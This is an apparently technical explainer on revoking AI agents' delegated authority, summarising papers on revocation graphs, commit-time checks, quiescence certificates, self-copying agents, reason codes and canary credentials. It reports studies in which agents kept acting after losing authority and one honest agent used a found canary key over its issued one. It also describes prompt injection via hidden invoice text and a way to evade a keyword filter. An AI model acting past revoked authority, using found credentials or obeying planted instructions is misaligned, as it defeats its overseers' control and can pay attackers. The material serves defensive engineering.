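When Alice withdraws the grant behind D-1, she stops one set of payments but leaves her other grants in place. If the company dismisses her, all her grants have to end, including any that everyone has forgotten. The company might also revoke the purchasing agent itself, either because it has bought a better one or because someone has stolen the agent's key.

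| Event | D-1, from Alice to the purchasing agent | D-2, from the purchasing agent to the payment agent | Alice's other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice withdraws the grant behind D-1 | Ends | Ends | Continue |
| The company dismisses Alice | Ends | Ends | End |
| The company retires the purchasing agent | The agent can no longer use it | The company can choose | Continue |
| Someone steals the purchasing agent's key | Ends | Ends | Continue |

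When the purchasing agent is retired routinely, Alice is still employed and still wants the invoices paid, so D-2 can either run until 17:00 or be replaced. To let it run, the payment service would have to keep accepting D-1 as D-2's parent while refusing requests from the purchasing agent itself. It is simpler for Alice to delegate directly to the payment agent. After a theft, D-2 has to end because the thief may have signed it.

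Somebody still has to pay the suppliers after Alice leaves. The company can stop the work and let the invoices wait, or it can transfer the work to a successor, Carol. To transfer it, Carol should make a new grant, and the authorization server should issue new delegations from that grant. If she does this before Alice's last day, the payments don't have to stop. The company should not replace Alice's name with Carol's in the old grant, because the record would then show an approval that Carol never gave. If Carol may approve only $2,000, the agents would also have a higher limit than she had the right to grant.

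### One agent with two principals

Suppose Bob, who runs the warehouse, also uses the payment agent, to pay couriers up to $200 each. For payments abroad, the payment agent passes some of its authority to a currency agent that the company's bank runs:

```
company -> Alice -> purchasing agent -> payment agent -> currency agent (at the bank)
company -> Bob   -> payment agent
```

The arrows from the company represent Alice's and Bob's status as employees, and the other arrows represent delegations. Dismissing Alice removes the arrow from the company to her.

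Shutting off everything below the missing arrow would stop both the payment agent and the currency agent, so Bob's couriers would go unpaid although nobody had revoked his authority. But if the company leaves the payment agent running for Bob, the agent may keep paying invoices for Alice. A company that follows the arrows only through its own records would also never find the currency agent, which should be shut off if Alice is the only person behind it.

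Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should lose its authority only if every path to it from the top used a revoked delegation. If *G* is the graph, *R* the set of revoked arrows and reach(*G*) everyone that can be reached from the top, those who lose their authority are

$$T=\mathrm{reach}(G)\setminus\mathrm{reach}(G\setminus R)$$

Before the dismissal, the paths from the company reach Alice, Bob and all three agents. Afterwards they reach only Bob, the payment agent and the currency agent. Alice and the purchasing agent therefore lose their authority, and Bob's work continues.

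This gives the payment service a list of active agents, which isn't enough to decide on a payment. The payment agent is still on the list because of Bob. If the service checked only the list, it would accept a $500 supplier invoice under D-2, although Bob never gave permission for supplier invoices. The company can avoid this by drawing a separate graph for each permission. The graph for supplier invoices has no arrow from Bob, so the payment agent drops out of it when Alice leaves. The service should also check the chain behind the delegation the agent presents, which for D-2 leads back to Alice.

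### VERA's requirements and tests

Liu and colleagues set five requirements for revocation:

1. A revocation names one delegation, not a whole credential, account or branch.
2. An agent with another valid path stays active.
3. An agent that has lost every path loses its authority, even if another organisation runs it.
4. A verifier can check the result from signed records that it already holds.
5. The system works out simultaneous revocations together.

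The last requirement matters if the company dismisses Alice and Bob on the same day. Removing only one of them leaves the payment agent a path through the other. A system that works out the effects of each dismissal from the original graph and combines the results will therefore never shut off the payment agent. In 39,991 sets of revocations on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. Updating the graph after each dismissal would also solve the problem.

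To let a verifier check the result, VERA supplies a path of signed, unrevoked delegations for every agent that stays active. For every agent that loses its authority, it supplies a list of all the delegations the agent accepted, and the organisation that runs the agent signs this list. Without the list, someone who wanted to cut off the payment agent could leave Bob's delegation out of the proof. In one test, the verifier rejected all 40 attempts to do this. Checking the proof for a graph of 1,000 agents took about 230 milliseconds, which is acceptable because the verifier does it once for each revocation rather than for each payment.

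Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one parent. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation:

| Method | Exactly the right agents lost authority | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | None |
| Remove the whole branch | 35.7% | Stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another parent |
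| Follow one organisation's records | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed into another organisation |

VERA's perfect score shows only that the program follows its rule, because the same rule defined the right answers. The workflows were also the researchers' own. In the code of 28 applications by other developers, Liu and colleagues found better evidence that sharing is common, since 31 of 47 workflow graphs had a component with more than one parent. Those graphs show the order in which components can run, but not who authorized whom. Loops also appeared in 29 of the 47 graphs, and VERA can handle loops only by treating each repeated call as a new event.

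VERA's rule assumes that any one path is sufficient. If a payment needs approval from both Alice and Bob, the payment agent should lose that authority as soon as either leaves, but the rule would let the agent keep it. VERA also doesn't deliver revocations, so its result is only as current as the revocations the verifier has received.

### A payment that waits in a queue

At 10:59 the payment service checks D-2, finds it valid and puts a $200 payment in a queue. At 11:00 the company dismisses Alice, and at 11:05 the payment reaches the front of the queue. If the service relies on its earlier check, it sends the money five minutes after Alice's dismissal. At 20 payments a minute, a six-minute queue holds 120 payments, worth up to $60,000 under D-2. The service would stop them all if it checked D-2 again just before sending each one.

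*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 cases, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the product still accepted an approval after something relevant had changed. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the approval, and carried out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy that allowed it. The vendors have fixed all 17.

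Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, in which the service checks the complete justification for a payment at the moment it makes the payment. For Alice's invoice, that means checking that

- her grant is still in force and covers this exact payment;
- the facts she relied on, such as the version of the invoice, have not changed;
- any earlier step, such as confirmation of delivery, is complete;
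- the payee and amount match what she approved;
- nobody has cancelled the task or shut off the agent.

All five facts have to belong to the same approval. Suppose Alice approves version 1 of an invoice, the supplier sends version 2, and Alice approves that too but then withdraws her second approval. The first approval is still live, and version 2 is the current invoice. A service that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version would find both and pay, although no live approval covers version 2.

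The check and the payment also have to happen in one indivisible step, or a revocation could arrive between them. This is easy when one database holds both the grant and the money. When two systems hold them, the approval system can issue a *reservation*, which permits one exact payment and expires soon. The payment service uses up the reservation as it pays.

A reservation can still work after a revocation. If it lasts for a time *τ* and each clock is off by at most *ε*, the payment can happen up to *τ* + 2*ε* after the approval system issues the reservation. With a two-minute reservation and clocks accurate to one second, a reservation issued at 10:59:50 could still work at 11:01:52. The company can shorten the reservations or make them revocable, but a revocable reservation requires another call between the two systems.

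The extra checking in Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. Computer-checked proofs show that no payment can pass without a complete justification, provided that every payment goes through the check and the policy lists every relevant fact. If the company forgets to list the supplier's bank details, the check won't detect that they have changed.

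### Can the agent notice the change itself?

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents stop when their authority disappears partway through a task. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Each model did 36 runs in each condition, on a service that did not check authority itself. The table shows how often the agent finished the task without authority:

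| Model | No signal | A notice during the task | A tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some runs. The first column makes the agents look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs they had no way to discover the change. When their ordinary tools could have revealed it, the agents still often went ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8 of 14 runs and Gemma in 13.

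A revocation notice worked well for the three strongest models. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12. Telling agents about revocations is therefore worthwhile, but the service should still check their authority.

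Tests of agents can miss actions taken after authority is revoked. On three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Santos-Grueiro revoked the authority just before the agent was due to change the customer's record. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the official scoring program gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In another experiment, coding agents running on the three strongest models fixed a bug, then tried to publish the result to a live system after losing permission. The protected service blocked all 12 attempts. In 11 cases, the agent instead published to a test system, which it had separate permission to use and which its instructions named as the fallback. Similarly, Alice's agents could put unpaid invoices on a list for Carol.

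### Work that has already left the company

Checks at the payment service cannot prevent every effect. Zhou and Zhang point out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. Once the payment service has sent a request to the bank, stopping it requires the bank's cooperation, and nobody can recall information that a recipient has already received.

Suppose the service sends the bank a $400 payment at 10:59 and the reply never arrives. Revoking Alice's authority at 11:00 prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. The company should ask the bank and, until it knows, count the $400 as possibly spent. The bank could recognize a retry with the same identifier. But an agent might instead split the payment into two of $200 with new identifiers, which the bank would have no reason to connect with the original.

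The company would like to know when Alice's authority can no longer cause anything new. Three common signs are unreliable:

| Sign | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The agent confirms that it has cancelled the task | Another system completes work that the agent has already handed over |
| The agent's process has stopped | A scheduled job or a remote agent carries on |
| The server has revoked the token | A service completes work it accepted earlier, or an agent uses another token derived from the first |

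Cancelling a task, revoking the agent's token and ending its process are not enough to stop work the agent has already queued. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a message in a queue before it shuts down. The controller confirms the cancellation, revokes the token and confirms that the process has exited. The message is still in the queue, so a remote worker can pick it up and complete the operation.

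### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that ends with a signed certificate. They call the result *root-scoped quiescence*, where the root is the source of authority that is ending, here Alice. It works as follows:

1. A central ledger retires Alice's authority in one permanent step. From then on, nobody can issue or widen a delegation under it.
2. The system finds all the work that currently relies on her authority, including queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations.
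3. Each service installs a *fence*, a rule that rejects any further action under the retired authority. It gives a receipt for every action that it accepted before the fence was in place.
4. The system matches every message that one service sent to another with a record that the recipient accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.
5. A verifier combines the services' signed reports.

The message matching is necessary because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left. One may check its outgoing queue just before sending a message, and the other may check its incoming queue just before that message arrives.

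The verifier can give three answers. *Quiescent* means that Alice's authority can cause no new action at any registered service, and that the services have accounted for everything they accepted before their fences. *Not quiescent* means that the verifier has found something still running. *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer never turns either of the other answers into "quiescent". The certificate doesn't mean that the agents are idle, that the task is complete or that anyone has reversed an earlier payment.

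The payment agent can continue its work for Bob. A job that began under Alice's authority can also continue under Bob's if his grant alone permits the same operation. The system has to check this and switch the job's authority in one step, without widening the operation. A job that needs approval from both Alice and Bob can't continue on Bob's authority alone. This method therefore also covers joint approvals, which VERA leaves out.

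### The 17-case test

Zhu and Wang tested their procedure on 17 cases. In several, a worker process scheduled an action before the shutdown began. It then confirmed that it had cancelled the task and attempted the action anyway. The runs differed in what the system had done in the meantime:

| What the system did | Runs | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
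| Retired the authority in the ledger, with no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the authority and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same, then restarted the system | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, with a process that had loaded the old records beforehand | 1 | Rejected |

The action was the same each time, so the fence caused the different outcomes. Retiring the authority in the ledger stopped new delegations but not work that the agent had already scheduled.

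The other ten cases included missing evidence, messages still in transit and a job that moved to a second principal. All 17 came out as expected, and a separately written checker confirmed the results. The checker also rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified and then given new, matching hashes. Everything ran on a local ledger with harmless test actions, so the results support the logic of the procedure but don't show how well real services would cooperate.

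The main difficulty is likely to be getting services to cooperate. Every service that could act on Alice's authority has to be on the list and able to install a fence. If the bank offers neither a fence nor a reliable way to ask about outstanding work, the answer may stay "indeterminate" forever. Alice's company probably doesn't need the full procedure if its own payment service makes all the payments. It would get most of the benefit from a fence at that service and a list of requests already sent to the bank.

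### Confirming that every gateway has stopped

A fence works only at the services that have installed it. The severed-link test in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* showed that gateways can miss a revocation their receiver has stored. Liu and colleagues also prove that nobody can predict this from the events up to that point, because those events can look the same whether or not the gateways miss the revocation.

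The monitor therefore starts with a fixed list of gateways, a fixed list of calls to watch and a fixed period. It reports the revocation as complete only if every gateway has confirmed it, every listed call has a recorded outcome, and no listed call succeeded or caused an effect. Otherwise it reports partial enforcement, missing evidence or a violation. If a gateway confirms late, an earlier violation stays on the record.

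In an audit of eight test cases, only one revocation was complete. Treating a revocation as complete once its notice was stored gave the wrong answer in the other seven. Waiting for confirmation from every gateway still gave five wrong answers, because a gateway can confirm after it has let a call through, or the evidence about effects may be missing. The monitor got all eight right, though its developers had also designed the cases.

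Sending the notice over a second channel may not help if the first channel fails. Keycloak, the identity server in these experiments, can push notices to a receiver or let the receiver collect them. Once a receiver acknowledges a pushed notice, Keycloak no longer holds it for collection, even if the receiver never passed it on. The company should keep the notice available until the gateways themselves have acknowledged it.

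### Agents that copy or replace themselves

Some agents can edit their own code, start copies of themselves or return to an earlier version. This creates new agents that nobody delegated authority to directly. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes a ledger outside the agents' control that tracks which version holds what authority.

If an agent is copied and each copy inherits the full remaining budget, the copies could together overspend it, just as two delegations with the same daily limit could. Under the proposed rule, the ledger divides the money between the copies and revokes the original's authority in the same step. In the prototype, the ledger also divides permissions, so only one copy may perform each type of action.

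When the company replaces version 1 with version 2, the ledger activates version 2 and shuts off version 1 in a single step. If these were separate steps, a crash between them would leave both versions able to pay, or neither, depending on the order. Version 2 receives only what version 1 had not spent, so if version 1 had used 90 of its 100 units, version 2 gets 10.

If the company later finds that version 1 was compromised, it can revoke version 1 and everything that descends from it. The ledger records every version's ancestors, so it can refuse a copy that has been offline for a month as soon as the copy tries to act. Nobody has to find the copy first. A routine replacement, by contrast, ends version 1's authority but leaves version 2 valid.

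An agent restored to an earlier version of its code gets a new identity and needs a new authorization. Restoring it does not recover money it has spent or reinstate a revoked grant, even if the code is identical.

A revoked line of agents can continue only with a new grant from an independent source. The ledger requires all the old agents to be inactive first, and deleting the revoked ancestor from the record doesn't meet this requirement. When the company gives Alice's work to Carol, the safe choice is likewise a new grant.

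The researchers tested 32 cases, of which the ledger should have allowed 14 and refused 18. They compared it with simplified versions of other rules:

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Accept the agent while its session lasts | 14 |
| Refuse any agent whose code or settings have changed | 18 |
| Revoke everything below a withdrawn delegation | 23 |
| Check each new version against the original limit separately | 29 |
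| The proposed ledger | 32 |

Refusing every changed agent is safe, but it blocked all 14 legitimate cases. Checking each version separately did almost as well as the ledger, and the three cases it missed included the copied budget. The totals depend on the researchers' choice of cases, so they don't show how much better the ledger would do in practice. The researchers also tested stopping the program at 16 points during a replacement, and each time it recovered with exactly one version active.

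They also tried the ledger with two public self-modifying systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In both, only the new version could act after the handover. However, they wrote the single edit to the Darwin Gödel Machine themselves and did not run its full self-improvement process. The prototype doesn't verify who is calling it, so a company would have to add proof of possession. It also allows each version only one parent, so two copies that later merge their code can't combine their authority without a new grant.

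## Handling failed checks and finding abuse in logs

Before it pays an invoice, the payment service has to check the signature, the caller, several timestamps, the chain of delegations, and the status of Alice and her grant. It should run these checks in a fixed order. It should also log a different reason code for each type of failure, so that an administrator can tell a failure caused by a slow clock from one caused by a stolen token.

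### One decision sequence

| Step | What must be true | Code if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request and its delegations are complete and in the exact format | `INCOMPLETE` |
| 2 | The service has the issuer's key, and every signature matches | `UNKNOWN_KEY` or `BAD_SIGNATURE` |
| 3 | The caller controls the key of the agent named in the delegation | `WRONG_ACTOR` |
| 4 | The time is within the delegation's limits | `NOT_YET_VALID` or `EXPIRED` |
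| 5 | No delegation exceeds its parent | `WIDER_THAN_PARENT` |
| 6 | Alice's grant is still in force | `GRANT_REVOKED` |
| 7 | Alice and every agent in the chain are in good standing | `PRINCIPAL_REVOKED` |
| 8 | The payment is within the permitted amount and running totals | `OUT_OF_SCOPE` |
| 9 | The log has accepted a record of the decision | `NO_LOG` |

If the service can't get an answer at step 6 or 7, it logs `STATUS_UNKNOWN`. The two revocation codes are separate because they call for different responses. After `GRANT_REVOKED`, Alice may simply make a new grant, but `PRINCIPAL_REVOKED` means someone should look for everything else running in her name. Published lists of codes may need additions. For example, Nelson's draft defines 22 codes, but none covers a caller that isn't the named agent.

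The order of the checks affects which error the log shows. Suppose Alice revokes a delegation at 13:00 and an agent presents it at 17:20, after it has also expired. Nelson's sequence checks revocation first and reports `RECEIPT_REVOKED`. The sequence in *Error Codes* checks revocation last and reports `RECEIPT_EXPIRED`. Both refuse the request, but an administrator who reads "expired" may assume that the agent was slow and give it a new token.

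Another drawback of checking revocation first is that the service looks up an identifier before it knows who wrote it. An attacker could copy a revoked delegation's identifier onto a forgery, and the log would show a revoked delegation instead of a forged one. It is better to check the signature first. If it matches, the service should run all the remaining checks, even after one fails, and log every fault. If the signature doesn't match, the service should stop, because the other fields could contain anything.

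*Bounded Agents* describes a working gateway of this kind. The gateway sits outside the language model and permits an action only if six conditions hold:

1. *Identity.* The caller is a verified member of the delegation chain.
2. *Scope.* The action is within the delegated permissions and budgets, and doesn't form a forbidden combination with earlier actions in the session.
3. *Context.* The request belongs to this task, this version of the policy and these parameters, so nobody can replay it elsewhere.
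4. *Approval.* If the action is hard to reverse, far-reaching or sensitive enough to pass a set threshold, the agent has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
5. *Evidence.* The gateway can reach the log.
6. *Intent.* The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

Nine validation rules specify how to apply these conditions. They require refusal if data is missing, a credential has expired, or an approval doesn't match the action's parameters, and suspension if an agent exceeds its budget. None of the rules mentions revocation, so Alice's company would have to add steps 6 and 7 itself. The six checks took a median of 0.05 milliseconds on a laptop processor, excluding network calls.

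### Why missing data should lead to refusal

If a check passes whenever its data is missing, an attacker only has to remove the data. One check in Nelson's draft has this weakness. A receipt can list the sources whose instructions the agent may follow, such as the user, and the draft describes checking an instruction's source against this list as the primary defence against instructions planted in documents. But the published pseudocode runs the check only if the request includes a field giving the instruction's source. A compromised agent could leave that field out and skip the check.

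DRS, the delegation system in *Error Codes*, is stricter. According to its *Security Model*, DRS refuses a request if it can't find the issuer's key or download the status list, if a token is malformed, or if the policy contains a field it doesn't recognize. The last rule matters during upgrades. Suppose Alice's company adds a daily limit to its delegations before it has updated every copy of the payment service. An old copy that ignored the unfamiliar field would make payments without enforcing the limit. Richer applies the same principle to the authorization server, which should report a token as inactive if it can't determine the token's state.

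*Bounded Agents* makes an exception to its own rule when nobody has declared the task. The gateway then skips the intent condition and applies the other five. The agent can't trigger this exception by deleting the declaration, because the declaration is part of a signed record. But a developer who forgets to write one loses the intent check without any warning.

Refusal can also block legitimate actions, as it does when a status server fails. Under the evidence condition, every payment stops if the log server's disk fills up or an attacker takes the server down. A company that adopts this condition needs a second place to write its log.

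### What to tell the caller

The error returned to the caller needs much less detail than the log entry. In a message to an IETF mailing list, Broyer quoted OAuth's error codes for bearer tokens. A single public code, `invalid_token`, covers tokens that are expired, revoked or malformed, and the agent may then request a new token and try again. The authorization server issues one if the old token had only expired and refuses if Alice has revoked her grant, so the agent doesn't need to know which happened.

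By contrast, a refusal in *Error Codes* includes the stage that failed and can include both the expected and received hashes. This helps a developer find a bug, but it also helps an attacker adjust a forgery. *Bounded Agents* assumes an attacker who watches which requests fail in order to map an agent's permissions. Hiding the reason for a refusal gains little when the token contains it, since anyone with the token can usually decode its limit and expiry time. Hiding the reason is more useful when it depends on facts held elsewhere, such as which suppliers the company has approved or whether it has noticed a theft.

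The service can also write one explanation for the administrator and another for the user. *Authorization API 1.0*, by Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, defines a standard interface for asking whether a request is allowed. In one of its examples, the administrator sees the number of the policy that failed, while the user sees only "Insufficient privileges. Contact your administrator". If the refusal included a reference number, Alice could ask an administrator about that payment.

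Some refusals need a way forward. If a supplier sends a $6,000 invoice, the purchasing agent has done nothing wrong, and someone may want to approve it. McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, proposes an extension to the same interface that marks such a refusal as "requestable":

1. The service refuses the payment and returns a reason code, an identifier for the decision, and a deadline for asking.
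2. The agent submits a request for approval and receives a reference to it.
3. The agent can stop and resume hours or days later, even as a new process.
4. If someone approves, the service runs its checks again. The approval alone doesn't permit the payment.

The identifier links the refusal, the request and the approval in the log. A refusal without the mark is final under this procedure, and a refusal for a bad signature should always be final. An agent could send Alice so many requests that she stops reading them, so the company should limit how many an agent can send.

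### Innocent and hostile causes

Each of the five faults can come from an accident or an attack. The log needs enough detail to separate them.

| Fault | Innocent cause | Hostile cause | Log fields that separate them | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched actor | The company redeployed the agent with a new key | Another agent found the token | Caller's key, network address, time of the last deployment | Refuse. If no deployment explains the new key, revoke the delegation and look for the leak |
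| Bad signature | A key rotation, or a program that cut off the end of the token | Someone edited or forged the delegation | Issuer, key identifier, age of the key list, length and hash of the token | Refresh the key list once. If the key was already known, refuse and alert the security team |
| Expired delegation | Clock drift or a backlog of work | A thief is trying an old token | Expiry time, the service's clock error, caller's key and address | Refuse and let the agent renew. Check the clock if many agents fail at once |
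| Revoked grant | The agent hasn't heard about the revocation, or has queued work | A compromised agent keeps trying | Time of revocation, time the agent received the notice, number of later attempts | Refuse and clear the agent's queue. Isolate the agent if it continues after the notice |
| Revoked principal | A scheduled job outlived the employee, or someone disabled the wrong account | Someone is using a former employee's authority | Principal, whole chain, time the account closed, creator of the job | Refuse everything under that principal. Confirm the person's status before restoring anything |

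As the Entra flaw showed, the log should keep the principal and the actor in separate fields. It should contain a hash of each token, never the token itself. The travel-booking agent found the payment agent's token in a log, and a detailed record of failures would expose more tokens if it stored them.

Nelson requires a log entry for every refusal as well as every approval, with the full context of the call, the reason code and a risk score for the session. Nelson argues that an agent influenced by planted instructions will attempt new kinds of action and test the limits of its scope. This is plausible, although an agent with a new assignment could behave in much the same way. Nelson would escalate three failures to the user: a revoked receipt, a change in the operator's instructions and a change in the program to be run. The list omits bad signatures, but the service should at least report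 one to the security team if it already had the right key.

### A thousand alerts a day

Suppose a large payment provider makes a million checks a day. If 0.1% fail for innocent reasons, the provider gets 1,000 false alerts. If its checks also catch five attacks, the share of alerts that are attacks is

$$\frac{5}{1{,}000+5}\approx 0.5\%$$

At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 84 hours of work a day. Reviewers who find nothing in 200 alerts in a row are likely to start closing them unread, including any that show real abuse.

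Many of these alerts have the same cause, so it helps to group them by agent and reason. The 1,005 alerts might break down like this:

| Cause | Alerts | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| One agent renews its tokens too late (`EXPIRED`) | 450 | 1 |
| One redeployed agent has a new key (`WRONG_ACTOR`) | 300 | 1 |
| A key rotation affects 42 agents (`UNKNOWN_KEY`) | 210 | 42 |
| Unrelated accidents | 40 | 40 |
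| The travel-booking agent tries a stolen token (`WRONG_ACTOR`) | 4 | 1 |
| Someone edits a delegation (`BAD_SIGNATURE`) | 1 | 1 |

A reviewer now has 86 groups, two of which are attacks. The key rotation affects many agents at once, so grouping by agent splits its failures across many groups. If the provider combines those failures into one event, 45 groups remain and 4.4% of them are attacks, about nine times the original share. The reviewer can also start with `BAD_SIGNATURE` under a known key, which has few innocent causes, and leave `EXPIRED` until last.

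An attacker may be able to hide in a large group of failures. A thief who used the redeployed agent's token that day would add only a few `WRONG_ACTOR` failures to the 300. The provider should therefore split the group by the caller's key. The 300 innocent failures share one new key, which should appear in the deployment records, while the thief's failures would have a key that isn't there.

Fixing the causes of false alarms also helps. Correcting the agent that renews too late would remove 450 alerts and raise the share of alerts that are attacks to 0.9%, even without grouping. Other false alarms come from the rules. Nelson's draft describes its replay check as blocking two simultaneous uses of a receipt, but the pseudocode rejects any second use in the same session. A developer who followed the pseudocode would flag an honest agent when it tried to pay its second invoice.

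### Decoy credentials

Another way to reduce false alarms is to plant a *canary credential*, which nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested whether canary credentials work against agents. The target was a mock service with made-up records and a deliberate weakness, a debugging page that revealed the real access key.

Decoys placed elsewhere on the service did not work. An agent running on a small model ignored them all in one session with each of two kinds of decoy, read the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six calls. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key on that page with a canary. Any client that used the canary was cut off for 15 minutes, even if it also held a valid key.

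A controlled study compared three versions of the service, with 20 sessions each and an even smaller model:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals a canary | 0 | 19 |

Removing the leak prevented the theft just as well as the canary did, but the canary also identified the attacker. Ghifiardi had told the agent where the debugging page and the export function were, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would find the bait unaided.

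Ghifiardi also ran groups of agents against the service on 14 November 2026. In one run, five attacking agents and one legitimate agent shared the service, and three of the attackers used the canary. The service revoked their access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving the bait. These times mostly reflect how long the agents took to try the canary, since the service revoked access immediately on first use. It then denied all 58 of their later requests, including new attempts with the canary minutes later, and the other agents kept their access.

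None of the attackers exported any records in that run, but this can't be credited to the canary, because all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist and would have failed anyway. The test program's own safety filter also blocked 19 of one agent's 40 calls. In another run, six agents shared one computer and completed only about five steps each before time ran out, and the service revoked none of them.

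The most important result for Alice's company came from a third run, in which the legitimate agent used the canary key. It had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, chose the key it found there instead and lost its access. Canaries normally produce few false alarms because honest people don't try keys they happen to find, but honest agents sometimes do. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating the use of a canary as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with something reversible, like the 15-minute cutoff.

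The company should first remove real tokens from its logs. It could then leave a canary, a fake token that triggers an alert when used, where the payment agent's token used to be. If one of the company's own agents uses the canary, someone should investigate even if no attacker was involved, because an agent that uses a credential it found instead of the one it was issued may do the same with a real one.

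All this evidence comes from one artificial service and two small models. A more capable attacker might recognize the bait or be better at finding the real export address.

### A test set

A company should test its payment service before relying on the reason codes. The simplest set starts from one valid request and changes one thing at a time. Here the payment agent asks to pay a $200 invoice at 10:00 under D-2, its $500 delegation:

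| Test | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid control | None | Payment goes through |
| Mismatched actor | The travel-booking agent sends D-2 and signs with its own key | `WRONG_ACTOR` |
| Bad signature | Someone changes the limit in D-2 to $5,000 and leaves the signature alone | `BAD_SIGNATURE` |
| Expired delegation | The test clock reads 17:20 | `EXPIRED` |
| Revoked grant | Alice withdraws her grant first | `GRANT_REVOKED` |
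| Revoked principal | The company disables Alice's account and leaves her grant in place | `PRINCIPAL_REVOKED` |
| Expired and revoked | Alice withdraws her grant, and the clock reads 17:20 | `EXPIRED` and `GRANT_REVOKED` |
| Wrong caller and forged limit | The travel-booking agent sends the edited D-2 | `BAD_SIGNATURE` only |
| No status | The tester disconnects the status server | `STATUS_UNKNOWN` |

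The valid control is essential because a service that refuses everything would pass all the other tests. After each refusal, the tester should also check that no money moved, since a service could log the right code and still make the payment.

A test for a single fault must contain no other faults. Editing the end time in a delegation file to make it expired also breaks the signature, so the service would refuse the delegation even if it never checked the time. The tester should move the clock or have the authorization server sign a delegation that has already ended. When testing revocation, the tester has to wait until the expected revocation delay has passed, or a correct service will seem to fail.

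*SentinelAgent*, a research system for checking delegation chains, may show why the expected code matters. Its 516 test scenarios include 20 with expired or replayed tokens, and it stopped all 20. But the paper credits this to the check that compares an agent's calls with a list of permitted ones, which, as described, does not involve time. The scenarios may also have contained a forbidden call, in which case stopping them is poor evidence that the system detects expiry.

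Five faults can each be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations. One is valid, five have a single fault, and 26 have several. A program can run all of them in seconds. *Bounded Agents* used a larger set of 99 delegation chains, each two to eight steps long, and the gateway correctly allowed 23 and refused the other 76. Alice's company could add two of the paper's test cases: a log that fails partway through a session and an approval reused for a different action.

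### Valid authority used for the wrong purpose

If a supplier's invoice contains hidden text with false bank details and the purchasing agent uses them to pay $4,900, all nine steps still pass. The payment looks ordinary in the log and gives no reason to investigate.

*Bounded Agents* catches some attacks of this kind by forbidding combinations of actions. An agent may read confidential files or send email outside the company, but not both in one session. Alice's company could likewise forbid an agent from changing a supplier's bank details and then paying that supplier. On the benchmark InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but this depended on a complete list of forbidden pairs. When the researcher removed one pair, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

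Checking combinations of actions can't stop an attack that needs only one permitted action. Among InjecAgent's other 510 attacks, which do direct harm, 60.4% still succeeded. The false payment is one of these attacks if the purchasing agent can pay an account number straight from an invoice. An attacker could also split a forbidden pair of actions between sessions, because the gateway tracks each session separately. The restrictions also reduced the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions that needed approval and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

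In *SentinelAgent* (April 2026), a small language model checks whether the description of a new task contradicts the user's original goal before one agent delegates the task to another. The model detected only 1.7% of malicious tasks at first. After training on 190 examples of delegation in government work, it detected 88.3% (±8.5 points).

That is a large improvement, but the model was tested on held-out parts of the same 190 examples, which probably resemble the training material. The paper also lists 88.3% as the result on its benchmark of 150 attacks, but no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage, so the figure probably comes from the smaller test. The same researcher designed the benchmark and the defence. The comparison caught only 13% of attacks that used careful rewording.

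The trained model also flagged 12.3% of harmless tasks. At a million comparisons a day, that would mean about 123,000 false alarms. *SentinelAgent* adds a rule that clears a flagged task if its description contains a harmless work-related word, such as "verify" or "calculate", and no suspicious words. The rule eliminated false alarms in the paper's tests, but an attacker who knows it can get a malicious task cleared by including a harmless word and avoiding the suspicious ones.

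Other checks in *SentinelAgent* restrict which calls an agent can make and what kinds of output it can return. In the benchmark, they caught every attack that the comparison missed. They wouldn't stop the false payment, because paying an invoice is a permitted call with a normal result.

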